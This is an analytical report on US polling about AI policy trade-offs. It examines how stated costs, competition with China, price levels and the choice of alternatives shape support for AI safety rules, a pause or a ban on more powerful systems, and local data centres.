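| AI Policy Institute in Robertson, July 2024 | None | 48% | about 33% |

Whether a question states a cost does not fully explain the differences between polls. Change Research named a cost and still found a 42-point margin for caution, while the institute named none in its July poll and found a margin of 15 points. How a question describes the lead may matter more. Fox News described it as the result of "rapid" advancement, and many Americans dislike speed in AI for its own sake (55% told Reuters/Ipsos this September that slowing AI down would be a good thing). The July poll presented staying ahead of China as a goal in itself, with no mention of haste, and about a third of respondents chose it.

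### Raising China halfway through a survey

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, ran something like a before-and-after test of the China argument. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the US or policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and repeated the question. This is a better way to measure the argument's effect than comparing different polls, because their samples, dates and wordings all differ.

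Support for the fastest development rose from 19% to 33%, while support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. The undecided share rose only from about 15% to about 17%, so most of the net loss in support for limits went to the fastest development. At least 24% of the people who had wanted limits (16 of every 66) must have stopped supporting them, and more if anyone moved in the opposite direction.

Because the same people answered the question both times, an unlucky sample or a change in the news cannot explain the 14-point rise. Asking twice also identifies people who favour limits only until someone mentions the possible costs, whom a single question would miss.

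The poll can't show how much of the shift the argument itself caused. A respondent who hears about China and then gets the same question again may guess that the pollster expects a different answer and give one. Others may repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would make the shift too small. The usual remedy is a control group, which answers the question twice with something unrelated in between. If answers shifted 14 points towards speed among people who heard about China and 4 points among those who heard about AI in schools, the China argument would account for 10 points. The group's summary doesn't mention a control group, sample size or dates.

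The test was also one-sided. Respondents considered the danger of Chinese leadership and then answered, without being reminded of the reasons for limits. In an election they would hear both sides repeatedly over months, so the effect might be smaller because of the rebuttals or larger because of the repetition. Support for limits fell 16 points after a single prompt, while support for the carbon tax in Washington State fell about 20 points over whole campaigns. This suggests that the China argument is strong or that respondents' first answers were weakly held.

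Even so, 50% wanted limits, against 33% for speed. This result is more believable because it does not help the advocacy group's cause. In its summary, the group concludes that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions, but concedes that rapid development "is still a minority position".

In the same survey, 43% of respondents agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the US. The share was 47% among Republicans and 37% among Democrats, but only 23% among Generation Z. Just 33% of respondents went on to choose the fastest development, so at least 10% thought a Chinese lead in AI was the greater danger but still didn't want the US to go as fast as possible. They may doubt that limits would hand China the lead, or think the US can stay ahead at less than full speed.

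In these questions, the US loses ground because China presses on while the US holds back, which an international agreement could prevent. But 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with such an agreement, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, voters split 51% to 49% over whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI rules, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans against. For many Americans, especially Republicans, the trade-off is therefore not just a product of how pollsters wrote the questions.

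### How much people value the lead

Choosing safety over leading in AI is evidence of worry only if people value the lead, and most Americans do. In spring 2025, researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it is that the US lead the world in AI. Of these, 72% gave it at least a 6 and 37% gave it a 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Ratings of how concerned they would be if China led were nearly identical. People who knew AI applications better rated US leadership as more important, but they were no more worried about China leading. The researchers infer that many Americans value the lead for the opportunities a promising technology offers, while their dislike of Chinese dominance has more to do with China than with AI.

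Support for US leadership in AI looked weaker in June 2026, though the survey used a different scale. Of 3,488 adults surveyed, 43% called it extremely or very important that the US be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% called it somewhat important and 22% called it not too or not at all important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The share calling it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 34% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. It was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

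In the Pew survey, 12% thought the US was ahead of China in AI, 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were level and 33% weren't sure. A question about ceding the lead to China therefore assumes a US lead that few respondents saw. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may feel that the US has no lead to lose by adopting strict rules, or may want to catch up and see the rules as a further handicap. Pollsters could tell these people apart by asking who is ahead before asking what people would give up, but none of the polls on the trade-off seems to have done so.

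In Change Research's 2025 poll, 65% of respondents also called protecting the US lead in AI a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. Since 62% wanted strict rules even if they made the country less competitive, at least 27% held both views. These respondents faced the hardest choice, because voters who care little about the lead give up nothing by supporting strict rules.

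People also agreed with arguments on both sides in the University of Maryland's August 2025 survey. According to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025), 59% to 69% accepted the arguments against regulation, while 77% to 84% accepted that it is better to prevent harm than to react to it. Respondents were concerned about China outpacing the US, but more concerned about dealing with harms only after they happen.

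An Associated Press-NORC poll this September allows the most direct comparison between support for staying ahead of China and something like worry about catastrophe. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition with China highly, but members of both parties mostly agreed on human control.

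The gap of more than 30 points is large, and "human control" is much closer to catastrophe than "safe and fair" or "risks and effects within the United States". But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. At least three in ten adults must have rated control as highly important and competition with China as less so. These people would give up little by choosing control, and they may make up much of the majority for safety in trade-off polls. About eight in ten also rated protecting workers as highly important, so it is hard to attribute the result to fear of losing control in particular. Keeping AI under human control also sounds like something no one could oppose, while some people object to competing with China at all. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that another country doing something was no reason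 for the US to do it too.

Many people may be like her. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans this spring how AI would affect various areas, only 5% expected a positive effect on US–China relations. People who see the race itself as one of the dangers of AI would hardly consider leaving it a sacrifice.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes the same kind of comparison as the AP-NORC ratings. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers, commissioned a survey in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The coalition's members stand to gain from guardrails and copyright protection, and the relative popularity of two goals doesn't show which one people would give up.

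### Do worried people choose differently?

None of these pollsters seems to have published results on the trade-off separately for people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who don't. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents by perceived risk in their seven-country experiment, but the proposals they tested didn't involve losing ground to China. Annenberg broke down support for regulation by pessimism about AI, but its question didn't mention a downside to regulation.

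A December 2025 Fox News poll probably came closest to testing whether concern about AI affects this choice. It found that 63% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI and 80% chose careful development. If every concerned voter chose careful development, then 46% of the less concerned did too. If every less concerned voter chose it, then only 68% of the concerned did. The published totals fit either case and anything in between, so they can't show whether concern made any difference. The pollsters could settle this from their existing data because they asked both questions in the same interviews, although "concerned about AI" covers far more than catastrophe.

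In AI Policy Institute polling before June 2024, 83% of Americans believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 82% preferred slowing AI development because of that risk, while 8% wanted to speed it up. In the institute's June poll, when the alternative was outpacing China, only 50% chose safety restrictions and 23% chose speed. If opinion was much the same in both polls, at least 33% of voters thought an AI catastrophe possible but did not choose the restrictions. Some of them were undecided, and thinking a catastrophe possible is a weak form of worry, but the result suggests that belief in the danger doesn't by itself determine which option people choose.

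POLITICO's poll allows a rough comparison based on a different worry, job loss. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 51% said that AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of MAGA voters. The non-MAGA group was also more willing to let China develop AI faster (54% against 42%). But the two groups differ in many other ways, above all in how much they trust Trump, who makes the China argument. Although MAGA voters were more likely to think that the administration had done enough to ensure that the US leads in AI (55% against 43%), they were less willing to risk that lead. Loyalty to Trump would explain all three differences just as well as worry about jobs.

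## Slower progress, slower growth and higher prices

Large majorities of Americans say they would accept slower AI development, the downside that pollsters mention most often apart from losing ground to China. But a slowdown would cost AI companies money, while most other people would lose only future benefits they may not expect anyway. Pollsters have hardly asked about slower economic growth, lost jobs or bigger bills, which would affect respondents directly.

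### Keeping the rules and slowing down

In 2025 Gallup, in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with America's position in technology, asked a nationally representative sample of US adults to choose between two priorities for government. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", accepting slower progress in what AI can do. Another 9% wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible", with fewer such rules if necessary, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

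Both options in Gallup's question came with a drawback, which many AI polls leave out. But "maintain" implies that the rules already exist, so people could have chosen that option just to keep things as they are. Gallup didn't specify which rules, and "data security" may have attracted people who worry mainly about stolen bank details.

Distrust of AI explains little of the 80% support for the rules. Among people who chose the rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who chose speed and 31% of all adults. From these figures, about 77% of people who trusted AI chose the rules, as did about 81% of everyone else. Distrust is not the same as fear of catastrophe, but support this similar among trusting and distrustful people probably doesn't depend much on worry.

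The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked about companies instead of government. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted quick development and faster breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. The majority for caution was smaller than in Gallup's poll, where it was about 90% excluding unsure respondents, possibly because "breakthroughs" sound like a bigger loss than "AI capabilities". Support for going slowly was 91% among baby boomers, 77% in Generation X, 63% among millennials and 74% in Generation Z.

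Neither pollster seems to have repeated its question in a 2026 publication. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, reports less optimism about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs, but gives no new figure for the choice between rules and speed. Axios (2026) focused its coverage of this year's Axios Harris results on a growing partisan gap in the reputation of AI companies. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and now scores 12 points higher. If that gap carries over into views on regulation, Republicans may become less willing to slow AI companies down.

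The closest thing to an update is a survey by Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance. It questioned 2,036 people online in late January and early February, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then considered principles with a drawback attached, then chose between competing positions. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% still rated verifying AI systems as important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% rated accountability as important even if it created legal liability for companies. Fathom says that support "barely moved" when it added these drawbacks.

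Both costs fall mainly on companies, so this stability is not surprising. Answers changed more when the alternative was attractive. Ninety percent of respondents said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them. But the public was split when the alternative was faster release with continued monitoring, according to Fathom. That alternative also offered children some protection, so choosing it didn't mean giving up on safety.

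### Who would lose from slower AI

Most Americans already call slower AI a good thing, and one reason may be that relatively few expect to gain from faster AI. In September 2025, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 3,154 adults what AI would do over the next ten years (AP-NORC, 2025). For the US economy, 22% expected AI to do more to help and 36% expected it to do more to hurt. For themselves, 22% expected help and 26% expected harm. Many of the rest weren't sure or expected little difference.

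Respondents are even more pessimistic about jobs. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected it to increase them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 41% of workers were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Slower AI progress might let these people keep their jobs for longer.

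Climate Power (2026), a campaign group with an interest in the result, found that 53% of Americans agreed that greater use of AI would raise their energy bills and 12% disagreed. *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* reports a 2026 poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, in which 63% were very concerned about the effect of data centres on electricity prices. A pollster who asked people to accept higher bills in return for slower AI would be assuming the opposite of what many of them expect.

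A question about slower growth would have a similar problem. Economists may think that delaying a productive technology makes a country poorer than it would have been, but people wouldn't see that loss in their bills. Delayed medical advances might be easier to imagine, especially for people who are ill or have a sick relative. "Breakthroughs" in the Axios Harris question could include new medicines, but the word doesn't bring to mind a particular patient waiting for a particular drug.

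Slower progress may bother heavy users of AI more than other people. Fathom found that its "super-users", who were somewhat more likely to be young, male and Republican, were consistently the most willing to give up governance for speed. Their willingness could reflect their politics or enthusiasm for technology as much as any benefit they would lose, and Fathom's summary doesn't separate these explanations.

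### What people would pay to reduce the risk

No published survey appears to have asked people how much they would personally pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, or whether they would accept a specific rise in taxes or prices, loss of economic growth, or delay to medical treatments to reduce it. It is therefore unknown whether people who fear catastrophe would pay more than people who don't.

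Fathom came closest. Axios lists higher costs for taxpayers among the trade-offs in Fathom's survey, but Fathom's summary reports no result for that item, and neither source gives a sum. Fathom also found majority support for every policy it tested to help workers, including 84% for retraining programmes. Taxpayers might well have to fund those, but the summary doesn't mention any cost to them.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses economic calculations and a comparison with COVID-19 to argue for spending up to 5% of GDP a year. During the pandemic, the US effectively gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This was an actual sacrifice rather than a survey answer, but the danger was already visible, governments had ordered many of the closures, and nobody voted on the loss beforehand.

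*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI ends in disaster, gives a much larger figure. In its model, a benevolent planner acting for a typical person would give up 70% or more of that person's consumption every year to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. Someone who spends $50,000 a year would be left with $15,000 or less. The figure is so high partly because the model assumes that people who survive the arrival of advanced AI enjoy lasting abundance, which extinction would take away.

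Few voters would accept a 70% cut, no matter how frightened they were. Even a cost of 5% of GDP would be about $5,000 a year per person, or over $400 a month. In the 2026 poll by AP-NORC and EPIC, the average American was willing to pay about $29 a month to combat climate change.

### Climate policy at a stated monthly cost

AP-NORC's September 2025 survey did include a household cost in a question about climate policy. It asked people to suppose that Congress was going to impose a fee on carbon to combat climate change, and that the fee would raise their household's monthly spending on energy, including petrol, by a stated amount. The pollsters randomly assigned each person one of six amounts, with about 500 people per amount.

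| Added cost per month | Support, 2025 | Neither, 2025 | Oppose, 2025 | Support, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 38% | 22% | 40% | 45% |
| $10 | 30% | 28% | 42% | 37% |
| $20 | 29% | 28% | 42% | 34% |
| $40 | 24% | 27% | 48% | 29% |
| $75 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 25% |
| $100 | 22% | 31% | 47% | 25% |

Support fell from 38% at $1 to 22% at $100. The small rise between $75 and $100 is within sampling error. Strong support fell proportionally more, from 19% to 6%. More than half of the lost support moved to "neither support nor oppose", so the higher price made people neutral at least as often as it made them opposed.

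The low support for a $1 monthly fee is the most surprising result. In the same survey, 73% said that climate change was happening, and 56% supported taxing companies on the carbon they emit, but only 38% supported a fee that would cost their own household $12 a year. Support was 18 points lower when the household paid $1 a month than when companies paid, and it fell another 16 points when the household paid $100 a month. The 18-point gap is only a rough measure of how much it matters who pays, because the two questions also differed in wording. Companies would also pass much of a carbon tax on to customers, so people may have been judging two descriptions of nearly the same policy.

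Support for small fees used to be higher. In an earlier AP-NORC poll, 57% accepted $1 a month and 39% accepted $10, according to CBS News' *Americans willing to pay to fight climate change (but only a little)*. The Washington Times (2019) reported a later round with 57% at $1 and 28% at $10. In those rounds the fee was added to electricity bills, while the 2025 question covered all household energy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. With the newer wording, support at $1 fell from 52% in 2021 to 38% in 2025, while the share who thought climate change was happening only slipped from 75% to 73%. Only 228 people were asked about the $1 fee in 2021, but sampling error would not easily explain so large a fall. Prices also rose a great deal over those years, which may have made people less willing to pay without changing their beliefs about the climate.

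The Washington Times reported that party and acceptance of climate change were the main factors that determined who would pay. Climate opinion suggests that people who accept that a problem exists are more willing to pay than people who don't, but that most of the public may still refuse a very small sum.

An average can hide that refusal because a minority willing to pay a lot can raise it. Suppose that everyone who supports a fee would also have supported any smaller one, and count each person as willing to pay only the highest listed amount they would accept. The two highest prices together had about 20% support in 2025. If that fifth of the public would pay $100 each, they add $20 to the average. Everyone else adds less than $3, for an average of about $23 a month. EPIC made the same point about its 2024 average of $36, which came mostly from the quarter of respondents willing to pay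 $100 or more.

### How far the climate comparison applies to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is probably that support depends on who pays. Nearly all the AI polls that name a domestic cost put it on companies or on innovation in general, so they are closer to the question about a carbon tax on companies. If Gallup's 80% fell in the same proportions as climate support did, 54% would back the rules at $1 a month per household and 31% at $100. This is only an illustration, since Gallup gave people two options and AP-NORC let them say "neither".

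In other ways, AI rules should be easier to sell than a carbon fee. A carbon fee works by making energy that people already use more expensive. Safety tests for the most advanced AI systems might add little to household costs, and if rules slowed data centre construction, many people would expect lower electricity bills. Views on AI rules are also less partisan so far, judging by Gallup's figures. A voter who hears that AI rules will cost her $40 a month might reasonably ask why, and opponents of regulation would have to convince her of the cost before it could put her off.

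It is harder to predict how the type of danger would change the amounts. People may pay more to prevent extinction than to limit gradual warming, because they and their children could die, or less if they think the danger is remote or that no American law could prevent it. Climate policy raises the same doubt about American law, since other countries' emissions would continue. But nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, whereas 94% of respondents in EPIC's 2026 results had experienced an extreme climate event in the past year. Those respondents were 34 percentage points more likely than the rest to believe in climate change.

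People can also find a price easier to accept in a survey when they are unlikely to have to pay it. AP-NORC's 2025 respondents imagined choosing between a Chinese-made electric car and a similar American one that cost more. When the American car cost $10,000 more, 53% still chose it. Only 22% supported a fee of $100 a month, which adds up to about the same amount over eight years. Car buyers would get a car for their money and could change their minds before paying. But only 17% thought it very or extremely likely that their next vehicle would be electric, so for most people the extra $10,000 was hypothetical. An extra charge to make AI safer could seem just as hypothetical if pollsters didn't say when it would start or how households would pay.

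Pollsters could compare worried and unworried people without a conjoint experiment by asking each respondent about an AI safety law at one of six monthly costs, assigned at random, as AP-NORC did with the carbon fee. If 62% of respondents were worried, as in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a sample of about 3,000 would contain some 1,900 worried people and 1,100 others. A ten-point difference in support between the two groups would be well outside sampling error across all six costs combined. It might not be at a single cost, where the comparison would involve only about 300 worried people and 200 others.

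## Support for a pause or ban when other options are offered

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The same people answered both questions, and the description of the ban was almost identical, so the change in alternative must account for nearly all of the 42-point difference.

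A ban would hold back every improvement that needs a more powerful AI system, so people would give up more under it than under most other AI policies that pollsters have asked about. Support for a ban could be strong evidence that fear of AI affects what people will give up, but that depends on which other options they rejected.

### Three policies, two at a time

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares three policies:

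- Under no regulation, AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. These would include guardrails to stop AI from evading human control or helping anyone to make bioweapons.
- Under the ban, it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research proved them safe.

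Each of the 1,007 respondents compared the policies in pairs.

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban | 19% |
| Mandatory standards or ban | 66% to 21% for standards | 13% |

These answers are consistent if many people prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation, because they would then choose the ban only when standards aren't offered. The size of this group can be estimated.

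1. Leave out people who weren't sure. Standards then beat no regulation by 91% to 9%, the ban beats no regulation by 79% to 21%, and standards beat the ban by 76% to 24%.
2. Treat standards as the middle option, so that people who like the ban best prefer standards to no regulation, and people who like no regulation best prefer standards to the ban.
3. The 24% who chose the ban over standards must then like the ban best, and the 9% who chose no regulation over standards must like no regulation best. The remaining 67% like standards best.
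4. The ban got 79% against no regulation. Only 24 of those points came from people who like it best, so the other 55 came from people who like standards best and the ban second.
5. That leaves 12% who like standards best but would rather have no regulation than a ban.

About 55% of those with an opinion therefore switch sides depending on the alternative. The assumption in the second step won't hold for everyone. Someone who thinks safety standards mostly protect big companies might prefer either a ban or no regulation to standards, and this suspicion is common. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% of adults said rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% said they would mainly protect the public. Even without the assumption, at least 29% of respondents must have chosen both the ban over no regulation and standards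 over the ban, because 63% and 66% add up to 129%.

The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for a ban. That seems right but incomplete, since only about a third of the ban's supporters chose it when standards were also an option. The rest still preferred halting more powerful AI to leaving it unregulated, which is a fairly strong preference.

The ban also led some people to choose no regulation, which got 8% against standards and 17% against the ban. The increase was largest among men (from 10% to 26%) and Republicans (from 9% to 24%). Among women, the share rose only from 7% to 10%.

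The 63% may be the more relevant figure while a bill in Congress to ban more powerful AI competes only with current federal law, which has few rules written for AI developers. But opponents of the ban could propose mandatory standards instead of defending current law, and on these figures most of the ban's supporters would accept those standards.

### Data centres with and without rules

The AI Policy Institute also asked respondents about new data centres in their own community. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose a ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on the AI systems, 38% chose a ban and 47% chose to allow them. The institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), calls the 47% "majority support", but it is a plurality.

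The guardrails offered were safety and security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and help for workers, such as retraining. None of these would make a data centre quieter or cut its use of water and electricity. The 19-point drop could mean that some people object to data centres mainly because of the AI they run, or that a list of protections makes any project sound better, especially if the list includes retraining at no stated cost to taxpayers.

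Support for the local data centre ban fell by a third when a regulated option was offered, from 57 to 38 points, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds, from 63 to 21. A data centre disrupts the local area whatever rules apply to it, so opposition to one depends less on the other options offered.

Opposition to data centres also varies with whether a survey offers a neutral answer. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, which did, 49% of adults opposed a local data centre, 21% supported one and 30% chose the neutral answer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll this autumn, about two-thirds opposed new data centres in the US and even more opposed local ones. Frequent users of AI are an exception. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big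 Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a poll in which 54% of people who used AI at least weekly favoured building data centres.

### Which questions named a cost

The AI Policy Institute says that most of its policy questions paired each option with "its strongest objection", but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) doesn't support this for the questions that produced the main results. The three choices between a ban, standards and no regulation, and the three on data centres, included no argument against any option. Respondents heard nothing about slower medical research, compliance costs or China pressing ahead. They could infer that a ban meant doing without better AI, but the standards option had no obvious drawback.

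Cost aside, the question's wording also favored standards over a ban. It described standards as including guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, but the strongest objection from people who want a ban is that nobody yet knows how to build guardrails that would reliably control a system more capable than its makers. Respondents who took the description at face value had little reason to choose a ban, since standards would give them both the protection they wanted and the new systems. The 66% to 21% result shows what people want if standards work, but it may be a poor guide to what they would want if standards had, say, a one-in-ten chance of failing.

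Another answer in the same survey suggests that this matters. Asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which is a conditional ban, 82% of respondents agreed and 8% disagreed. At least 61% agreed with this but did not choose the ban over standards. This is partly because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The ban offered alongside standards would also apply immediately to anything more powerful than today's systems, while AI smarter than humans may have seemed a long way off.

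The institute included objections in several of its other questions. It reports that support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, four of which mentioned something people might lose.

| Question | Objection in the question | Oversight | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
| Required safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
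| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | No stated loss, but a case for moving quickly and staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review process before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
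| Government-led or company-led standards | No stated loss, but a claim that companies understand AI best | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing | Too much influence over companies, slower AI development | 59% | 23% |

Support averaged about 66% in the four questions that mentioned a drawback and about 69% in the other four. Mentioning red tape or slower innovation therefore seems to make little difference, as in Fathom's survey, though the eight questions also differed in the policies they asked about.

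So the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which pollsters give different wordings to randomly chosen parts of the sample. But between 1,005 and 1,007 people answered each of the eight questions, so everyone seems to have seen all of them. Some of the variation probably reflects who would be in charge. Among Democrats, 56% supported national-security testing, which the question described as work the federal government was already doing under Trump, while 72% supported a bill in Congress to require safety tests. Among Republicans, 65% supported the first and 72% supported the second.

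Among policies that called for stronger oversight, the one with the lowest support was outside this group of eight: shared international safety standards. The institute's question included the objection that these standards could slow US progress while China continued without restrictions. Overall, 55% were in favour and 26% against, with 49% of Republicans in favour. Both the mention of China and a general dislike of international agreements could have lowered support.

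### The sponsor and the sample

The institute describes itself as a non-profit that does independent research and polling. It also campaigns for more cautious AI development and hopes to persuade Congress, so a finding that voters of both parties want binding rules, and want them more than a ban, is useful to it. It wrote the questions and ran the survey itself. To its credit, it published the wording of every question, so readers can see that the main ones included no objections.

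Respondents came from online opt-in panels. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points for the whole sample, far too small to affect any of the three main results, but about nine points for the 215 respondents under 35. Margins of error also assume random selection, which opt-in panels don't use. The institute says that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions and got similar answers. But YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the two could share the same faults.

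The institute's survey may misrepresent younger voters. It found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Polls that recruit people at random found more worry among the young. The AP-NORC poll this autumn found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll found that 65% of under-30s thought AI bad for society, against 53% of people aged 40 and over. The questions differ, which might explain some of the discrepancy. But young people who join online panels may be unusually keen on technology, and some may click through without reading. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks but did not remove them.

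If respondents saw the questions in their published order, they also reached the choice between a ban and standards after fifteen other questions on AI policy. Several of those mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks, and in one, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI systems. These questions probably raised support for both the ban and standards relative to no regulation, but their effect on the choice between the two is harder to guess.

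### Other polls on stopping or pausing AI

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It asked about "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Of those surveyed, 30% said such AI should never be developed (Future of Life Institute, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). About another third said developers should wait until it was safe and controllable, so 64% in total chose one of these two cautious options (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

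The survey did more than the AI Policy Institute's to remind people of what they might miss, because it also asked them to rate the possible benefits of superhuman AI. Of the respondents, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, and 59% said the same of competing with other countries. Many people must have wanted these benefits and still thought developers should wait. But none of the questions stated that waiting would delay the benefits or let another country get them instead.

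Respondents also rated several approaches to advanced AI one by one. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe had 64%. At least 37% must have supported both, even though the two policies are incompatible, so these ratings can't show which one people would choose. Neither the think tank nor the AI Policy Institute had much reason to argue against caution. America's New Majority Project had reason to, and its argument about China reduced support for limits on rapid AI development.

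A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026 offered slowing down as an alternative to stopping. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely and more wanted to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). CBS attributes this to beliefs about what AI could bring, as most Americans thought that the US must develop AI faster than China to be competitive and expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. Stopping AI completely is more drastic than the AI Policy Institute's ban, which would leave existing systems in use, but in both cases most people favored caution and few chose the strictest option when a milder one was available.

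Narrower bans get more support. In the Verasight survey, 80% supported giving the federal government power to block risky AI systems case by case. The Program for Public Consultation found majorities in both parties for an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Fewer people would lose something they want under either measure than under a broad ban. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, so a proposal only to slow AI starts with majority support.

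### Whether the most worried people choose the ban

People who fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to choose a ban over standards, since they expect the most harm if standards fail. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) break down the answers by sex, age, party, race, education and 2024 vote, but not by concern about AI, so the closest available comparison is whether groups with more concerned people chose the ban more often.

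| Group | More concerned than excited about AI | Chose ban over no regulation | Chose ban over standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 58% | 21% |
| Women | 65% | 68% | 21% |
| Aged 18–34 | 41% | 64% | 24% |
| Aged 35–49 | 50% | 53% | 20% |
| Aged 50–64 | 53% | 61% | 19% |
| Aged 65 and over | 73% | 74% | 21% |
| Democrats | 61% | 73% | 26% |
| Independents | 55% | 60% | 19% |
| Republicans | 52% | 56% | 18% |
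| College degree | 57% | 63% | 13% |
| No college degree | 55% | 63% | 25% |

Women were much more concerned than men and chose the ban more often when the alternative was no regulation, but men and women supported it equally when the alternative was standards. Voters aged 65 and over were the most concerned age group and the most supportive of a ban over no regulation, but their support for a ban over standards was average.

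However, concerned voters could be three times as likely as everyone else to choose the ban without the table's group averages showing it. If 30% of concerned voters and 10% of everyone else chose the ban over standards, support would be about 25% among people aged 65 and over and 18% among those under 35. The gap between women and men would be less than four points. Sampling error could easily hide differences of that size.

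The clearest gap is between voters with and without a college degree. The two groups were about equally concerned, but 13% of those with a degree chose the ban, compared with 25% of those without one. Similarly, in the Future of Life Institute's survey, an immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for people without a degree and for households with incomes under $50,000, but not for graduates or for households earning over $100,000. Support for stopping AI may therefore have as much to do with education and income as with fear. People with less education and income may expect to gain less from better AI, or may doubt that companies would follow standards.

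Democrats were the most likely to choose the ban over standards, and they are also the most likely to fear extinction. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. Fear of catastrophe leading people to choose a ban would produce this pattern, but so could Democrats' greater readiness to regulate business, and three party averages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

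A week before the AI Policy Institute's survey, 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the institute's survey, 21% of likely voters chose the ban over standards. If opinion was the same in both samples, at least 6% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't choose the ban. The true share is probably much higher, because some people must have chosen the ban for reasons other than extinction.

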